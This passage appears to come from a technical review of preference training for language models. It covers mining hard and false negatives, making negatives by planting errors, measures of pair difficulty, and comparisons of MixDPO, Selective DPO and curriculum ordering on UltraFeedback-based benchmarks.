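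A wrong solution can also contain many correct steps, and training against the whole solution penalizes those too. To avoid this, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) cut each wrong solution short in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. After every step, they sampled continuations to estimate how often the model could still reach the right answer, and they ended the negative at the first step with the lowest estimate. In the shirt example, the $68 solution would end at the step that merges the two percentages.

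The preferred responses were solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so this tests mining with demonstrations. DPO with the shortened negatives performed as well as SFT trained on about eight times as much data. DPO with whole wrong solutions as negatives did not improve on SFT.

### Mining with demonstrations alone

Setlur and colleagues assumed that the demonstrations were right and treated a sample as wrong if its final answer differed, so they needed no separate answer key. This check works whenever demonstrations end in a short answer that a program can compare. Mining hard negatives becomes risky for tasks without such an answer, such as replying to a customer complaint.

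Suppose 10% of a generator's responses are at least as good as the demonstration. A random negative is then a false negative 10% of the time. If a perfect scorer picks the best of N samples, the pick is a false negative whenever any of the N is that good, which has probability 1 − 0.9^N. That is 57% for eight samples and 99.9% for 64. Without a check for false negatives, a better scorer and more samples both make them more common.

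A reward model trained only on demonstrations and samples is far from a perfect scorer because it partly measures style. Its highest-scoring samples would be those most like the demonstrator's writing, which are not necessarily the best. Choosing negatives with it could even help, because the demonstration and the negative in each pair would share surface features. None of these experiments tests that, and the share of false negatives among the top samples would probably still rise as the reward model improved.

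Researchers who train search systems encountered this problem earlier. Their negatives are passages that the system ranks highly for a query but that nobody has labeled relevant. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reviews the evidence. On MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, a ranking score rose from 0.261 with random negatives to 0.299 with negatives found by keyword and 0.330 with negatives mined by the system itself. But the developers of another system, RocketQA, estimated that 70% of the top unlabeled passages were relevant. They filtered the negatives with a slower, more accurate model and reached 0.370, although RocketQA may also differ from the earlier system in other ways.

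A developer with demonstrations could filter in the same way by asking a stronger language model whether each mined response is really worse. The filter is only as reliable as that model's judgment, and using it amounts to collecting preference labels from an AI. The survey also lists label smoothing, which trains toward a probability such as 95%, instead of 100%, that the positive is better. This limits the margin but barely reduces the weight of a pair whose false negative already outscores the demonstration. At a margin of −3, the weight falls only from 0.95 to 0.90.

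Avoiding the highest-scoring samples takes less work. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025) describes drawing search negatives at random from the top 100 results and mixing them with an equal number of random negatives. For language model responses, the flat part of Xiao and colleagues' table suggests that using a negative with an average or below-average score hurts performance only slightly. However, their scores came from a strong reward model trained on preferences, and a reward learned from demonstrations might not identify that range reliably.

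### Making a negative by planting an error

A developer can also avoid needing a check by damaging a good response on purpose. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did this with image captions written by people, changing one fact at a time. In "two brown horses beside a red fence", for example, they made the fence blue. Most of their negatives were edits of this kind, which keep the caption's author and style the same and change its length little or not at all. They trained only a small scoring layer on top of a fixed vision-language model.

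Both alternative kinds of negatives failed. When the negatives were captions of other images, the scorer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model. When they were captions written by a model, it scored 36% on the same benchmark, below chance, and its best-of-N picks mentioned more objects that weren't in the picture. Best-of-N selection also made responses worse in Sun and van der Schaar's experiment with GPT-4's demonstrations.

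In a simplified model, Li and colleagues show that a scorer trained with edited negatives still learns the right order as long as fewer than half of the original captions are wrong. If the share of wrong captions is q, the margin is ln((1 − q)/q), the same as in the earlier example with a single quality feature.

Edits can go further and make surface features favor the negative. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) worked on political opinions. They generated statements that kept a person's wording but reversed the opinion, and paired them with statements that kept the opinion but changed the wording. They proved that if surface similarity favors the negative on average, giving that similarity less weight lowers the pairwise loss. In the earlier two-feature example, the surface feature favored the demonstration instead.

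The same approach can make a generator's best samples usable as negatives. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which introduces a test for reward models, describes making small edits to top-scoring responses so that each gains one specific fault. In the shirt example, a developer could change the discount to 15% in the correct answer that checks its result. This turns the sample most likely to be a false negative into a true negative in the generator's own style. The edit has to be consistent throughout the response, or the reward model can learn to detect the contradiction instead of the mistake.

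Planted errors may still differ from the ones a model makes on its own. Li and colleagues found that their scorer ranked a model's own captions less well than its benchmark results suggested. They then used automatic checks to label the model's captions and retrained the scorer on them. The retrained scorer did worse on every reward benchmark, but the captions it picked had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower than that of the original models' captions.

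## Ordering and filtering pairs by difficulty

With a fixed dataset, a developer can train on easy pairs before hard ones, leave the hard ones out, or apply a different loss to them. When a discriminator trains alongside a generator, the pairs get harder automatically as the generator improves. Most research on these choices uses DPO on labeled preference pairs. The results conflict, partly because researchers measure difficulty differently.

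### Three measures of difficulty

The difficulty measure that takes the least computation is the rating gap, the difference between the ratings that a person or a language model gave the two responses. A pair with a small gap counts as hard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratings that come with UltraFeedback, so it needs no extra computation.

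A pair can also count as hard because a model has trouble learning it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained a model with DPO on half of a dataset, computed its loss on each pair in the other half, and averaged this loss over three random splits. The average correlated closely with how late in training a model learned to order the pair (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93). Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the pairs with the lowest loss.

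Difficulty can also be a property of the prompt. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sampled ten responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model, and treated prompts with a low average score as hard.

One pair from UltraFeedback shows how these measures can conflict. The prompt asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The preferred response explains over several sentences that hyenas are animals and have none, while the rejected one says they have around 100. The ratings are 10 and 2, so by rating gap this is one of the easiest pairs in the dataset.

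The pair's loss could still be high. Suppose that training on the other half of the data lowers the log-likelihood of the preferred response by 30 nats and that of the rejected one by 10, because the preferred response is longer and has more tokens whose probability can fall. With Gao and colleagues' β of 0.01, the margin is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80, worse than the 0.69 of a model with no preference. The prompt is easy for a model that rejects the false premise in nine of ten samples, but hard for one that usually invents a number.

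*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that DPO has trouble correcting pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly, and notes that hard-to-learn pairs are much longer. DPO measures each likelihood relative to the starting model. If that model favors the rejected response by 50 nats and β is 0.1, training has to reach a margin of 5 to make the two responses equally likely. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. An explicit reward model avoids this problem because its scores don't start from a language model's likelihoods.

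The measures agree to some extent. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with wide rating gaps also tended to have wide gaps in a strong reward model's scores. They also report that rating gaps correlate positively with Gao and colleagues' losses. Taken literally, this would make wide-gap pairs harder to learn, but Pang and colleagues present it as agreement between the measures. However, responses whose embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) were further apart tended to have smaller rating gaps. *CLewR* (2026), a paper on machine translation, treats pairs of similar translations as hard. An embedding-based measure that did the same on UltraFeedback would tend to label pairs with small rating gaps as easy.

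### Small rating gaps in UltraFeedback

Pang and colleagues first divided UltraFeedback into three levels by rating gap and trained an SFT version of Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each. The model did better on AlpacaEval 2 as the gap widened. On the hard pairs, which had the smallest gap, the loss fell more slowly and the margins stayed small. The three sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the trend. The trend also fits the Qwen experiments, in which gains rose until the quality gap reached about 0.55.

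They attribute the poor results on hard pairs to likelihood displacement, in which both responses become less likely during training. When two responses are similar, an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. But their training curves for the three levels show only loss, accuracy and margins, not likelihoods. They also tried four existing remedies for displacement, three that change the loss and one that filters the data. All four had lower length-controlled win rates (4.25% to 8.13%) than ordinary DPO (9.37%). Unless the remedies were badly tuned, displacement is probably not the whole problem.

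The paper's own method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from wide to narrow gaps and uses DPO until the gap drops below 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 hard pairs, about 12% of the data, it switches to SFT on the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO and Selective DPO, which used the easiest half of the data, as measured by held-out loss.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate | Llama 3 8B, raw win rate | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, length-controlled win rate | Mistral 7B, raw win rate | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
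|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73 | 10.19 | 3.9 | 2.39 | 1.24 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 | 5.14 | 4.72 | 10.0 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85 | 30.43 | 20.5 | 3.91 | 5.47 | 10.2 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 | 7.67 | 6.71 | 10.2 |

MixDPO has the best AlpacaEval 2 scores for both models, but on Arena-Hard it trails ordinary DPO by almost four points on Llama and roughly ties it on Mistral. Its final SFT stage may also protect other abilities. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy fell from 38.5% to 30.5% after ordinary DPO but stayed at 38.5% with MixDPO. This fits the earlier finding that adding an SFT loss to SimPO restored its math score.

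The ordinary DPO models in the table are public releases that other researchers trained, so they may differ from MixDPO in more than the method. Pang and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison, in which every model began with the same DPO stage on the sorted easy pairs. They then continued with DPO on the hard pairs, stopped, or switched to SFT. Switching to SFT gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, with only a small drop in the raw win rate.

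Any short SFT stage might help, since SFT reportedly counteracts DPO's tendency toward long responses, but it also matters which pairs get which loss. A test of noisy ratings swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that the hardest pairs got DPO and the slightly easier ones got SFT. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%, although the amount of SFT was the same. Because the swap moved the hardest pairs out of SFT and into DPO at the same time, it doesn't show whether they are especially good for SFT or especially bad for DPO.

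The hardest pairs may not have a right order. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest difference between ratings, so a gap below 0.5 would usually mean a tie. All five hard pairs they print are exact ties. In one, both responses fill a blank with "infuse" and differ only in whether "into" or "to" follows. If the label of a tied pair is arbitrary, half of such labels are wrong, and in the earlier example with one quality feature, the reward then learns nothing about quality. SFT avoids the problem because it doesn't require the responses to be ranked correctly. These results are weak evidence about near misses with a known order, such as the $68 answer in the shirt example.

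Raising the threshold to 1 sent more pairs to SFT and lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.48%. Raising it to 1.5 sent about half the data to SFT and lowered the win rate to 3.80%, the level before DPO. Other measures of difficulty also lowered the win rate, to 7.05% with a reward model's scores and 8.75% with embedding distance. But those two runs used a tenth of the main run's learning rate, so the change of measure may not have caused the drop.

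### Dropping the pairs a model finds hard

Gao and colleagues argue for leaving hard pairs out. They trained four SFT models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs. Models trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs did better than models trained on all the pairs in random order. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, this method, Selective DPO, raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

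These gains were less robust when Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as judge. Selective DPO had slightly lower length-controlled win rates than ordinary DPO for both models, though its raw win rates were higher. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favors longer responses, which would raise the raw win rate more than the length-controlled one.

They attribute the harm to model capacity. To test this, they trained Qwen 2.5 models on the smaller dataset in easy-to-hard order and looked for where performance peaked. The 3B model peaked after the easiest 64% of the pairs and the 14B model after 81%. Larger models evidently train well on more of the sorted data, but the number of updates grows along with difficulty in such a run, so they may be holding up under longer training rather than harder pairs. Difficulty seems to depend somewhat on the model, since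 a 7B model did slightly worse with a 3B model's ranking than with its own.

Mislabeled pairs are another possible explanation. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked the labels of several preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model's ranking matched the labeled order for only 70% to 80% of the pairs.

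Gao and colleagues tried to rule out mislabeling by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. But reversal helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. If, for example, 25% of all labels are wrong and four fifths of the errors fall in the hardest 40%, then half of the labels in that group are wrong both before and after the reversal. A better test is to reverse only the labels that disagree with a reward model's ranking. This raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama, far less than filtering did. The small gains support the explanation that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity, provided the reward model can rank close pairs correctly.

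### Hard prompts

Xiao and colleagues tested selection by prompt difficulty, and their test is cleaner because it compares sets of equal size. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they paired the best and worst of five samples from the model being trained. They then ran DPO on pairs from either the hardest quarter of the prompts or the same number of prompts drawn at random from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the last column averaged over three random draws.

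| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Random draws from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 |

The hard prompts improved every model, but they helped the two weaker models less than other prompts did. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the strongest of the three, they helped almost as much as the other prompts. This resembles the effect of model size on hard pairs, although here the models also differ in their earlier training.

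Average reward is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Reward models usually learn by comparing responses to the same prompt, which leaves undetermined a constant added to all of that prompt's rewards, so a low average may partly reflect the topic. Still, when Xiao and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts into four groups, GPT-4o's difficulty labels agreed with the ranking in more than 85% of cases. The comparison also does not control for the gap between the two responses in each pair, which could be smaller when all five samples are bad.

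Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts worked better than using all of them. The Tulu model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 38.89%, compared with 34.37% for the full set and 33.48% for a random 30%. The gain therefore came from which prompts were kept, not from using less data. The researchers chose the 30% share by testing several on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the result. On Arena-Hard, the gain over the full set was 1.3 points.

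They also tried to improve results on the hard prompts by using better preferred responses. Taking the best of 20 samples did not help. When Llama 3 70B wrote the preferred responses, one version scored 34.41%, about the same as the full set, and another only 26.08%. They conclude that the model's capacity is the limit. This variation is the closest to training on demonstrations, but it also meant that the two responses in each pair came from different models. That did harm in the safety experiments with GPT-4o and could account for some of the drop here.

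Djuhera and colleagues conclude the opposite about prompts: that challenging ones produce stronger alignment. Their evidence is that a language model labeled most prompts in popular preference datasets as medium or hard. This describes the datasets but does not test whether alignment would be weaker without the hard prompts.

### Does easy-to-hard order help?

*Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) reports an early result in favor of ordering. Its method, Curri-DPO, starts with four rated responses per prompt and always uses the best as the preferred response. The negative is the worst response in the first round of DPO, the third-best in the second and the second-best in the last. After each round, the trained model becomes the new reference model, so every margin resets to zero and each new pair starts with a weight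 of 0.5.

Curri-DPO improved on ordinary DPO by up to 7.5 points on WizardLM, a set of test prompts, and by up to 5.1 on UltraFeedback's test prompts. These gains do not isolate the effect of ordering, because Curri-DPO also had an updated reference model and three times as many pairs as ordinary DPO, which used one per prompt. Pattnaik and colleagues report that introducing the pairs in order also beat pooling them, which is a more direct test of ordering.

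Two later comparisons kept the pairs the same and changed only their order. Gao and colleagues found that the easy pairs worked about equally well whether sorted or shuffled. Xiao and colleagues trained the Tulu model on all prompts from easy to hard and got 33.78%, slightly below the 34.37% for random order. In translation, *CLewR* reports that Curri-DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO with Gemma 2 9B for five of six target languages on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, though every difference was below one point.

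Pang and colleagues found that sorting all the pairs from easy to hard beat random order. Part of the gain may come from filtering out hard pairs rather than from the order itself. They used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate toward zero by the end of training. If one schedule covers the whole sorted run, the last 12% of the pairs train at about 1% of the peak learning rate on average, so sorting nearly removes the hardest pairs from training. Stopping a sorted run at its best checkpoint has a similar effect.

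Curri-DPO uses the same prompts in every round. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead ranks all pairs together by a model-dependent measure. This adds a complication, because the mix of prompts can then change during training along with the difficulty of the negatives.

### Applying this to demonstrations

Nearly all of these experiments rely on ratings or preference labels, and they train a language model with DPO rather than training a separate reward model. They therefore give only indirect evidence about learning rewards from demonstrations. Curri-DPO is the closest to that setting, because it keeps the preferred response fixed while the negatives improve. A developer could imitate it without ratings by taking negatives first from the base model and then from the SFT model. MixDPO's remedy can't be used with a separate reward model, because SFT raises the likelihood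 of responses and a reward model doesn't assign them likelihoods.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, do learn rewards from demonstrations. A language model writes safe refusals to seven categories of harmful requests, and each category gets its own reward model. Difficulty enters afterwards, when they train the policy with GRPO. For each prompt, they multiply the policy's updates by a coefficient whose main part is

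σ(δ) / σ(average δ),

where δ is one minus the similarity between the demonstration and the policy's response. If the average δ is 0.4, the coefficient is 0.84 for a response that matches the demonstration and 1.15 for one with a δ of 0.8. A second factor compares the category's average reward gap with and without outliers, so it is close to 1 unless outliers are large.

Cheng and colleagues describe samples with large coefficients as easy, but also say that the method concentrates on the most challenging cases. Both descriptions can be true, because a response unlike the demonstration is easy for a reward model to recognize but also marks a prompt on which the policy is still far from the expert. They report better safety than all their baselines without a loss of usefulness. That result is for the whole method, including the balanced data and separate rewards, and the scaling does not change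 which pairs the reward models learn from.

Filtering by loss could be useful when training the reward model itself, because false negatives tend to have high loss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs contain false negatives and 80 of these are among the 200 pairs with the highest loss. Dropping those 200 pairs would reduce the share of false negatives from 10% to 2.5%. In the example with one quality feature, the fitted weight on quality would rise from 2.2 to 3.7. Filtering would also remove 120 correctly ordered pairs, many of them probably near misses.

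Dropping the pairs with the highest loss works only if the reward model already measures quality reasonably well. If it relies on a surface feature such as length, those pairs are the ones in which the negative is at least as long as the demonstration. Dropping them would remove the pairs that could teach the reward model to stop relying on length.
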